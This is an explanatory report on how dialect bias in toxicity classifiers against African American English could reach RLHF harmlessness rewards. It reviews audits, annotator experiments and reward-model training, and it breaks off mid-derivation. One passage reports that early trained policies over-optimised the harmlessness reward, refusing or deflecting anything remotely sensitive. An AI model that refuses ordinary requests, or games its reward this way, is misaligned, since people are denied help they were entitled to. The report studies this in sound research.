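# How racial and dialect bias in toxicity classifiers can reach the harmlessness rewards used to train language models

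## What are toxicity classifiers, harmlessness rewards and African American English?

A toxicity classifier is a model that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. Online platforms use toxicity classifiers to moderate posts. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also use these classifiers to clean the text a model learns from and to measure how much abuse the finished model produces. Since 2019, researchers have reported that these classifiers mark harmless posts in African American English as toxic more often than comparable posts in Standard American English.

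Harmlessness rewards came after toxicity classifiers. Developers train chatbots by scoring their replies, and the harmlessness reward is the part of that score that penalises harmful replies. Judgements about what counts as harmful may come from crowdworkers or from a classifier trained on their labels. The racial and dialect bias found in toxicity classifiers could therefore affect harmlessness rewards too, though it is harder to say whether it does, and how much.

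### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1997 estimate of nearly 33 million speakers, about 80% of African Americans. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016) notes that not all African Americans speak AAE and that some of its speakers are not African American.

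Linguists describe AAE as rule-governed, as does *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025). AAE speakers follow consistent patterns, so a sentence can be ungrammatical in AAE just as it can in textbook English. Four features come up often in the research.

Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" and "are", as in "We better than before" for "We are better than before". Linguists call this the zero copula. An unchanged "be" marks something that happens regularly, so "He be driving" means that he drives habitually and is not an error for "he is driving". Speakers can also mark a single negation twice, as in "He don't have no camera" for "He doesn't have a camera". This pattern follows rules. When Ziems and colleagues wrote code for it, they had to restrict it to indefinite nouns, such as "a camera" but not "the camera". In writing, spelling often follows pronunciation,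 as in "iont" for "I don't", "talmbout" for "talking about" and "dey" for "they".

In African American English, "his ass" can work as a pronoun, so "I divorced his ass" means "I divorced him". Ziems and colleagues warn that such phrases may be misclassified as obscenity.

Researchers disagree about what to call African American English (AAE). Many papers write African American Vernacular English (AAVE), while Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, prefer African American Language (AAL). The variety it is compared with is called Standard American English (SAE), White Mainstream English or white-aligned English. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, avoid the word "standard" because they think no dialect deserves that title. The objection is fair, but this report uses AAE and SAE because they are still the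 most widely understood pair. "Standard" here means only the variety that US schools teach.

### How a toxicity classifier works

Toxicity has no settled definition, but a common one, adopted in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), is language so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably make someone leave a discussion. To build a classifier, a developer first collects texts. Harmful posts are rare (at most 3% of tweets, according to a figure cited in that paper), so developers tend to search for them using keywords or topics that attract abuse. People then label each text, and the developer trains a model to reproduce the labels.

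Zhou and colleagues trained a typical toxicity classifier. They took 86,000 tweets that annotators had labelled hateful, abusive or neither, and merged the first two categories, which gave 32,000 toxic tweets and 54,000 non-toxic ones. The annotators had seen only the text of each tweet, without the user's profile or the surrounding conversation. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa, an existing language model trained on general text, on these labels. The model learned what counts as toxic from the labels alone, with no stated rule.

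A trained classifier gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it picks a threshold, such as 0.5, above which a text counts as toxic. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text. The usual measure of these mistaken flags is the false positive rate, which is the share of non-toxic texts that the classifier flags.

In an invented example, a classifier reads 1,000 harmless posts, 900 in SAE and 100 in AAE, and flags 45 of the SAE posts and 20 of the AAE posts. The false positive rate is 5% for SAE and 20% for AAE, so a harmless post in AAE is four times as likely to be flagged. This gap is called "over-flagging". The rate over all 1,000 posts is 6.5%, which looks low and hides the gap because AAE makes up a small share of the sample.

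Real classifiers show this kind of masking. One trained by Zhou and colleagues classified 94% of its test tweets correctly, but it flagged about 65% of the tweets that contained ordinary swear words and that annotators had judged harmless.

However, the false positive rate is calculated using human labels, which can be wrong. If annotators mistakenly marked a friendly AAE tweet as abusive, a classifier that makes the same mistake is counted as correct, and the measured gap comes out smaller than the real one.

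### How a language model gets its reward

The standard account of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, called labellers, first wrote examples of good replies, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. The labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply, which are called preference data.

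From the pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and puts out a single number, $r(x, y)$. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that a labeller would prefer the chosen reply. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on this difference, whatever the labeller's reason for choosing. If labellers tend to reject replies in one dialect when the content is equally good, the reward model can lower its loss by giving replies in that dialect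 lower scores.

In the last step the reward model scores the language model's own replies, and training adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to earn more. Without a brake the policy may drift into odd text that happens to score well. The researchers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

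Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. Averaged over the policy's own replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets how much that divergence costs. (Ouyang and colleagues also tried an extra term that keeps the policy good at predicting ordinary text.)

The penalty can be very small. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a similar procedure at the AI company Anthropic with the coefficient set to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was typically less than 0.1 points of reward. By the formula above, a lead of 0.1 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 52.5% against 47.5%. Bai and colleagues suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. A penalty this small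 would do little to stop a language model from picking up a quirk in its reward model.

A later variant, direct preference optimisation, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so any habits that shaped those pairs still affect training.

### Where harmlessness comes in

Ouyang and colleagues' labellers could take toxic language into account when they ranked replies, but harmlessness was not collected separately, and the training data put helpfulness first when the two conflicted. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with a task and picked the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, such as helping plan a bank robbery or using toxic language, and picked the *more harmful* reply.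 The other reply then counted as the better one in training. The first batch of data held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide by intuition what made a reply harmful, and did not screen them for agreement with one another or with the researchers. When the researchers checked afterwards, they and the workers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So the harmlessness half of this reward model learned from the unguided reactions of US crowdworkers, much as toxicity classifiers do.

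The harmlessness reward was also easy to satisfy crudely. In an earlier phase of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to over-optimising for harmlessness, because a reply like "I can't answer that" already scores well and the model only has to learn which requests to treat as harmful. If dialect were one of the cues it used to decide, AAE speakers would get more of these answers.

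### Where researchers get AAE text

To test for dialect bias, researchers need AAE text, preferably with an SAE version that means the same, so that they can compare the two scores (a paired-text test). The three main sources of AAE text all have known faults.

The oldest is the dialect-alignment classifier of Blodgett and colleagues. They gathered 59.2 million location-tagged tweets sent by 2.8 million US users in 2013, looked up the census block group each tweet came from (a small area, typically with 600 to 3,000 residents), and averaged the racial make-up of the places each user tweeted from. A statistical model then learned which words go with which neighbourhoods, and it uses the words of a new message to estimate how far the message aligns with African American, white, Hispanic or Asian communities. In the model, "talmbout" is about 810 times as probable in African American-aligned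 language as elsewhere. The method also picks up grammar indirectly. Habitual "be" occurs about 12 times as often in the tweets of users the model aligned with African American communities as in those of white-aligned users.

The model is limited because it uses neighbourhood as a stand-in for dialect. Blodgett and colleagues call their census figures a "rough proxy" for who the author is likely to be. The model also counts words one at a time, so it cannot detect a missing "is". When it was used on web pages, which differ greatly from the tweets it was built on, human annotators found AAE features in fewer than half of the sampled documents it had picked out. The tweets are also old now, but researchers still use them. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) used 110,000 of them as a baseline for human AAE, alongside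 272 transcribed interviews with native speakers.

Rule-based translation rewrites SAE text with AAE features. VALUE, a system by Ziems and colleagues, has rules for 11 features, including the zero copula and multiple negation but not habitual "be". Mire and colleagues used ten of its rules to turn a question about a partner's iPhone PIN into "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Researchers can translate thousands of prompts and replies this way and know exactly what changed. Three AAE speakers from Atlanta checked each of 2,556 sentence pairs, and a majority accepted 91% to 98% of the changes, depending on the rule. But the program applies its rules wherever they fit, while real speakers choose when to use a feature. Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that the density of features "may appear exaggerated". A low score for a translated text might therefore reflect its oddness as well as its dialect.

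Human-written pairs avoid that problem. For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write SAE versions of 2,019 AAE tweets. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) supplies more pairs, including a human rewording of "Moms always buyin groceries like they preparing for a nuclear winter". However, the two versions in a pair can differ in meaning. Native AAE speakers checked 156 of the Groenwold pairs and judged 90% of them equivalent. In the remaining 10%, a difference in score may have nothing to do with dialect. The dialect-alignment classifier also selected the original tweets, so the pairs still depend on what it counts as AAE.

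Researchers can also write both versions themselves. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses 35 such pairs. The two texts in each pair have the same content, and the AAE features come from a documented inventory. This method gives researchers tight control over the texts, but the set is very small.

### The chain

People label texts as toxic or harmless, and a classifier learns to reproduce their labels. A developer then trains a language model, using the classifier's score as a reward or to filter the training data. Developers evaluate the trained model, often with a toxicity classifier again. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, scored InstructGPT's output with Perspective API, one of the most widely used classifiers. How much of the original error against AAE remains after each of these steps?

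Bias could also reach the reward model without a toxicity classifier. Bai and colleagues trained theirs on crowdworkers' own judgments of harm, and if those crowdworkers read AAE the way toxicity annotators do, the reward model could learn the same bias from them.

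## How much more often do toxicity classifiers flag African American English?

In audits from 2019, classifiers flagged tweets in AAE about twice as often as tweets in SAE. When researchers counted only the flags that contradicted the human labels, the gap was at least fivefold. Much of the gap comes from vocabulary, chiefly swear words and reclaimed slurs that AAE speakers often use without hostility. In audits from 2025 and 2026, two classifiers and filters still flagged AAE about twice as often or gave it about twice the score, but one widely used service showed almost no gap on harmless text.

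### The 2019 audits

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) first examined the labels in two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train classifiers. The Davidson dataset (2017) has 24,783 tweets that crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset (2018) has about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none. Sap and colleagues used the dialect-alignment classifier to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, then correlated that estimate with the labels.

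AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" and 0.36 with "abusive", where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with the labels for hatred was much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" in the Davidson dataset and 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta dataset. These correlations alone do not show that the annotators were wrong, because the AAE tweets in these datasets may have been ruder than average.

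Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets left out of its training data. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset wrongly marked 46.3% of AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of white-aligned tweets. The one trained on the Founta dataset wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

The 46.3% is a share of the tweets that annotators had not labelled "offensive". They had labelled some of these "hate speech", so not all of them were harmless. The group was also small. Judging by how the researchers split the data, the test set held only about 840 tweets without the "offensive" label across all dialects.

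The same classifier was more accurate overall on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). Annotators had labeled most AAE tweets in the dataset offensive, so a classifier that leaned towards "offensive" usually matched their labels. The classifier trained on the Founta dataset favored white-aligned tweets by failing to flag 30.5% of those that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with only 4.2% of the AAE ones.

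Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on the much larger Twitter collection used to build the dialect-alignment classifier, to see whether the pattern held outside these datasets. On average, the first classifier gave AAE tweets a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The second gave them average probabilities of 24.6% and 11.4% of being abusive. Sap and colleagues then used tweets from survey participants who had stated their own race, which avoids guessing dialect from words. The gap was smaller for these tweets, which is unsurprising because not all African Americans write in AAE. The first classifier gave 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors.

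Perspective API, a commercial product, behaved similarly when Sap and colleagues tested it. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, 95%. In December 2018 they also used it to score collections of tweets. The correlation between AAE and the toxicity score was 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, but only 0.06 in 100,000 randomly chosen tweets. The stronger correlations therefore seem to depend partly on how researchers picked the tweets for those two datasets.

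Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used a simpler model and more training datasets. They added three datasets to the Davidson and Founta ones. Two from 2016, one by Waseem and Hovy and one by Waseem, are labeled for racism and sexism, and one from 2017, by Golbeck and colleagues, is labeled for harassment. They trained a logistic regression on each of the five datasets. This type of model adds up a learned weight for every word and short phrase in a tweet. They then applied all five classifiers to tweets by users whose language was mostly aligned with African American communities (1.1 million tweets) or with white communities (14.5 million). They drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group.

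| Training dataset | Label | AAE tweets flagged | SAE tweets flagged | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, tweets with the n-word ("-a" spelling) | Ratio, tweets with "b*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
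| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The percentages in the table are flag rates. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so Davidson and colleagues could not tell which flags were mistakes. Every classifier flagged AAE tweets more often than SAE tweets under the labels shown. The one exception in the study was the "racism" label in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which the classifier gave to 0.1% of AAE tweets and 0.3% of SAE tweets.

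### How much of the gap is swearing?

The AAE tweets in these samples contain more swear words and slurs, and a sceptic can object that the classifiers respond to those words whoever writes them. In Davidson and colleagues' data, the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which many Black speakers use casually among themselves, appeared in about 2.25% of AAE tweets and 0.15% of SAE tweets. "B*tch" appeared in 1.7% of AAE tweets and 0.5% of SAE tweets.

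This vocabulary also affected whose tweets ended up in the training data. Davidson et al. collected tweets for their dataset by searching for terms from a hate-speech word list. Some of the listed terms that were common on Twitter are also common in AAE, so the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets.

Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of the two words (last two columns of the table). Most gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the n-word, for example, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset marked 57.8% of the AAE tweets as hate speech and 64.5% of the SAE tweets. One gap widened. Among tweets with "b*tch", the classifier trained on the Founta dataset marked 7.4% of the AAE tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the SAE tweets.

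These matched results are weaker evidence against dialect bias than they appear. When the harmful labels are combined, the classifiers trained on the Davidson and Founta datasets flagged at least 99% of the tweets containing either word in each dialect, so the rates could hardly differ between dialects.

The two words are also too rare to account for the overall difference. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset marked 22.2% of all AAE tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of all SAE tweets, a gap of about 14 percentage points. Even if it flagged every tweet with either word, and no tweet contained both, the two words would add about 4 points to the AAE rate and 0.7 to the SAE rate, which would explain a little over 3 of the 14 points. The rest must come from other words, grammar or what the tweets were about.

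Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of word choice and grammar. They trained two classifiers on the Davidson and Founta datasets, this time using BERT, a language model that reads words in context. They applied both classifiers to 50,000 tweets that the dialect-alignment classifier had rated as very likely AAE. They were able to replace swear words with milder words of similar meaning in about 6,000 of these tweets, and compared the results before and after.

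After the swaps, the share marked "offensive" by the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset fell from 96% to 64%. With the Founta dataset, the share marked "abusive" fell from 68% to 51%, and the share marked "hate" fell from 28% to 5%. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated this part of the study in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and broadly confirmed the result, though the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

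Even after the swaps, the classifier marked 64% of the tweets as offensive, more than twice the 28% it marked in the full AAE sample. Leftover swearing probably explains some of these flags. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 rewritten tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. But the classifiers also flagged sentences with no swearing. "Nah you my man bruh" had contained the n-word before the swap, and afterward one classifier still labeled it offensive and the other labeled it abusive.

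To study grammar, Harris and colleagues examined tweets containing typical AAE words and phrases, such as "finna" (about to), "he be" and "don't never", which they grouped into four categories. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset marked 25% to 29% of the tweets in each category as offensive, about the same as in the full sample. The researchers concluded that these four kinds of grammar have little influence.

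That conclusion is narrow because every tweet in the study was AAE. Tweets without a listed phrase could still have a missing "is" or an AAE spelling, so the test compared some AAE tweets with others. It did not measure whether the same sentence would have scored lower in SAE, a comparison Harris and colleagues name as future work. The smallest category also had only 138 tweets.

Resende et al. (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, compared six tools for scoring toxicity or sentiment, using text from YouTube, Twitter and two sets of spoken interviews. Most of the tools still showed bias against African American English expressions after statistical controls for grammar, categories of words and the meaning of each utterance.

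The objection is therefore right that vocabulary drives much of the gap, but the flags can still be wrong. Perspective API's score of 95% for "I saw his ass yesterday" is a mistake, even though a swear word caused it. But whether flagging a casual swear word counts as an error depends on what the label means. According to Harris and colleagues, "offensive" in the Davidson dataset covers any profanity, harmful or not, so a classifier that flags friendly swearing is applying the label as it was trained to. This becomes a problem when a developer treats that label as a measure of harm.

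### Has the gap shrunk?

The newer audits use different tools and texts, so they don't establish a trend. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a free and widely used classifier, on 10,000 AAE and 10,000 SAE tweets from the same 2013 Twitter collection. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for SAE, a ratio of 1.9. This is close to the ratios of about 2.1 from Sap and colleagues' 2019 figures for the same collection. The average "identity hate" score was nearly nine times as high for AAE, although both averages were below 0.05.

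However, Ghimire did not control for profanity, and his false positive rates assume that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. The median AAE tweet scored only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets pulled up the average, as one would expect if particular words were responsible. His audit shows that an older model with the old problem is still in circulation, but he did not test the successor that the classifier's documentation now recommends.

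Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, come closest to answering the profanity objection, because they changed only the dialect of harmless captions. They audited filters that screen requests to image generators. They had a language model, GPT-5.4, rewrite 2,400 captions from SAE into AAE and four other dialects. One caption described a boy on a skateboard.

One of the filters, an open-source classifier called NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.58% of the harmless SAE prompts and 32.37% of the AAE versions. Suppose 1,000 people write a harmless prompt in SAE and another 1,000 write the same prompts in AAE:

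- SAE: 1,000 × 0.1558 ≈ 156 flagged
- AAE: 1,000 × 0.3237 ≈ 324 flagged

The filter blocks about 168 more of the AAE writers, or one in six, for requests it would have allowed in SAE. At the rates Kim and colleagues report for two other filters, the counts would be 38 and 81 for LatentGuard, and 2 and 1 for OpenAI's Moderation API.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the filters were reacting to unusual text rather than dialect. They added random typos to the SAE prompts until a separate model judged them as far from the originals as the dialect versions were. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so unfamiliar text was not the cause there. Typos alone raised LatentGuard's rate by 3.1 points, compared with 4.3 points for AAE, so its apparent dialect bias on harmless prompts may be largely a reaction to odd spelling.

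The translation is the weak point because no native speakers wrote or checked the prompts, and the language model sometimes added to them. In one case, "unmade bed" became "unmade bed all messed up", and NSFW-T's score for the whole prompt rose from 0.07 to 0.69. Some of the overall increase may come from such additions or from exaggerated dialect, which is also a problem with rule-based translation.

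The near-zero figure for OpenAI's service is encouraging, but the service also flagged only 30% of the *harmful* prompts in SAE and 27% of those in AAE, whereas NSFW-T flagged 72% of those in SAE. A filter that flags little will wrongly flag few prompts in any dialect. Plain captions are also an easy test, since they contain none of the words that caused most of the problems on Twitter.

Commercial services still handled those words badly in 2024. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API, between March and August 2024. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and posts about Black people, and often treated words such as "black" as a sign of hate speech. On one set of short social media posts, false positive rates ranged from 41% for OpenAI's service to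 77% for Google's. The study did not compare AAE with SAE.

There is still no current false positive rate by dialect for the dedicated toxicity classifiers that developers have used most, based on posts that AAE speakers wrote and people checked for harm. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review from October 2026, still cites the two 2019 audits as evidence that classifiers penalise AAE.

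## Why do annotators label it as toxic, and do the same habits enter preference data?

Annotators mark harmless AAE as toxic partly because they misread it. Annotators called fewer AAE tweets offensive when researchers told them that a tweet was probably in AAE and that some of its words are harmless in that dialect. Developers' sampling adds to the problem because they look for abusive posts by searching for words that are also common in friendly AAE.

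The people who labelled preference data may well have had the same habits, but they compared two replies from a language model, which removes part of the error. I found no study that measures how dialect affects their judgments of which reply is less harmful, so any effect of these habits on preference data is an inference.

### What happens when annotators know the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested the misreading in their 2019 paper, using 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets that covered different dialects and toxicity labels. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and split them into three groups that saw different information. Five workers in each group rated each tweet, answering yes, maybe or no to whether it was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The last two columns give the share of "yes"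 answers for AAE tweets.

| Group | What workers saw with an AAE tweet | Workers | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to you |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The tweet alone | 110 | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | A note that an AI system thinks the tweet is in AAE | 143 | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Race | A note that the author is probably Black | 81 | 30.1% | 18.0% |

On the "anyone" question, both notes lowered the average rating significantly. On the "you" question, only the note about race did.

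All three groups rated the same tweets, so the tweets' content cannot explain the drop. But beyond what the table shows, the instructions for the dialect and race groups also explained that the "-a" spelling of the n-word and the ending "-ass" are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The race group also saw a worked example, "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game", with the answer "not toxic". Some of the drop may therefore come from this guidance on specific words. Sap and colleagues add that workers may have answered more leniently to avoid seeming prejudiced. Garg and colleagues warn that such notes can also backfire and reinforce annotators' biases.

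A lower rating is also not always more accurate. The sample included tweets that earlier annotators had marked as hateful or abusive, and Sap and colleagues had no separate judgements from AAE speakers to compare the ratings with. The experiment shows that annotators' judgements of AAE depend heavily on context they normally lack, but not how many of the control group's "yes" answers were mistakes.

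Annotators who label real datasets often know even less about the dialect. Davidson and colleagues point out that the Founta dataset's annotators were in Venezuela, and that its creators did not consider whether these annotators understood English well enough. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that people who do not speak AAE are over-represented on Mechanical Turk. Hiring experts may not help much, since the classifier trained on the expert-labelled Waseem dataset still flagged AAE tweets more often.

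### Which annotators rate AAE as more toxic?

Prejudice is an obvious possible explanation. To test it, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked people in the US to rate how offensive and how racist various posts were, and then to answer questions about their own attitudes (*Annotators with Attitudes*). One set of questions measured "racist beliefs", meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment towards racial minorities.

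In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five were AAE posts chosen to avoid swearing, such as one that begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". People with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. None of the attitudes measured significantly predicted how offensive people found these posts.

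The same beliefs correlated far more strongly with offensiveness ratings for posts that insulted Black people. The correlation was −0.513, which accounts for about 26% of the variation, so people with stronger racist beliefs found these posts much less offensive. The paper's abstract mentions "strong associations" between annotators' ratings and their identities and beliefs, which fits the results for anti-Black posts much better than those for AAE posts.

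In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Of these posts, 270 were in AAE and could contain swearing. Conservatives and people with traditional values rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive. The link between racist beliefs and higher offensiveness ratings for these posts was not quite statistically significant. Conservatives also rated the AAE posts as more racist, especially those with the "-a" spelling of the n-word.

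Annotators' race made no significant difference to how toxic they rated AAE, although Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had expected white annotators to rate it as more toxic. One possible reason is that Black Americans disagree among themselves about AAE. Only about 80 of the 641 participants were Black, so the study could also have missed a small difference.

These correlations can only explain why some annotators give higher ratings than others. If nearly everyone misreads a phrase the same way, the correlations won't reveal the error, so their weakness doesn't contradict the 2019 experiment. Together, the two papers suggest that unfamiliarity with the dialect matters more than open prejudice, although neither compares the two causes directly.

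Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues also checked whose judgements Perspective API's scores resembled. For AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly (by 0.14) with the racism ratings of people who believe in one "correct" English than with those of people who do not. The researchers describe this as a pilot study, but the result is what one would expect if a classifier learns the views of particular annotators along with their labels.

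### How sampling adds to the error

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that even if every label is correct, a classifier may learn and amplify misleading links between AAE and abuse.

Suppose AAE and SAE speakers are equally likely to write abusive posts. A developer finds 1,000 abusive posts by searching for swear words, and 400 of them are in AAE because those words are more common in that dialect. The developer then adds 9,000 harmless posts chosen at random, 900 of them in AAE.

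- AAE: 400 of 1,300 posts are abusive, or 31%
- SAE: 600 of 8,700 posts are abusive, or 7%

In this dataset, an AAE post is more than four times as likely to be abusive as an SAE post. A classifier that uses dialect as a clue will score better on similar data but will also flag more harmless AAE posts in other data.

Real datasets contain similar quirks. The word list used to collect the Davidson dataset included "bird", "charlie" and "yankees", which can be slurs but usually are not. When Sap and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the dataset, it treated these words as evidence *against* hate speech, because the search had brought in so many harmless uses. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one user wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier trained on it may partly learn how those three people write.

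In the Founta dataset, the words most strongly associated with the "hateful" label were the "-a" spelling of the n-word and its plural. When Sap and colleagues excluded tweets containing them, the correlation between AAE and "hateful" fell from 0.14 to 0.05. The correlation between AAE and "abusive" rose slightly, so these words cannot explain it. Misreading and sampling probably both contributed to the correlation with "hateful", since annotators had to judge the n-word without knowing who was using it.

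### Who labelled the preference data?

Ouyang and colleagues hired their labellers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian, two as Black, and only 17% gave their nationality as American. Many of these labellers may have had little contact with AAE.

The workers Bai and colleagues hired were more like the annotators in the 2019 experiment. Most came from Mechanical Turk and lived in the US. Of the 143 who answered a survey, 79% were white and 8% were Black. Only one of the 28 in the "select" group, which got high-priority tasks, was Black. At an early stage, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, so the habits of a few could have had a large effect. Neither survey reported whether any of the workers spoke AAE.

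The two companies also gave workers different guidance. Bai and colleagues mostly left workers to decide for themselves what was harmful, but some of their instructions touched on swearing. They told workers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things. In a later message to the select group, they suggested giving the assistant a list of curse words and asking what came next, without distinguishing between hostile and friendly swearing. In the same message, they suggested treating factual errors as harmful, so a reply could lose a harmlessness comparison for reasons unrelated to abuse.

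Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether each reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text. They had labellers mark specific problems instead, such as sexual content or insults to a protected group. Their guidelines for the final evaluation, which were separate from the training instructions, defined harmless replies as ones that avoid harm to people, property, the environment and important institutions. They also warned against "abusive, threatening, or offensive language".

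For borderline cases, the same guidelines told labellers to ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant. The labelling form also had a box for replies that were "inappropriate for customer assistant". These criteria could count against AAE even when nobody finds it toxic, because some people expect customer service in standard English. The published guidelines don't mention dialect.

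Ouyang and colleagues screened their labellers. Candidates had to agree with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement, and say which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify. Such screening can remove careless labellers, but it would catch someone who misreads AAE only if the test included AAE and the researchers had read it correctly themselves.

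Once hired, the labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Bai and colleagues' figure of about 63% is for agreement between workers and researchers, so the two aren't directly comparable. Both leave plenty of room for disagreement, but disagreement alone doesn't produce dialect bias. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, leaving the habits that labellers share.

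Ouyang and colleagues' labellers largely shared the same preferences. The team split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. If most labellers also shared a dislike of AAE, a reward model could learn that too.

### How does comparing replies differ from labelling posts?

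A toxicity annotator reads one post, usually written by a stranger, and decides whether it is toxic. If AAE makes the post seem a little more hostile, that may be enough for the annotator to label it toxic. A preference labeller chooses between two replies, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

Suppose labellers treat any reply in AAE as if it were worth $d$ points less than it really is. Call the true worth of the two replies $q_1$ and $q_2$. If both are in AAE, the difference that labellers act on is

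$$(q_1 - d) - (q_2 - d) = q_1 - q_2.$$

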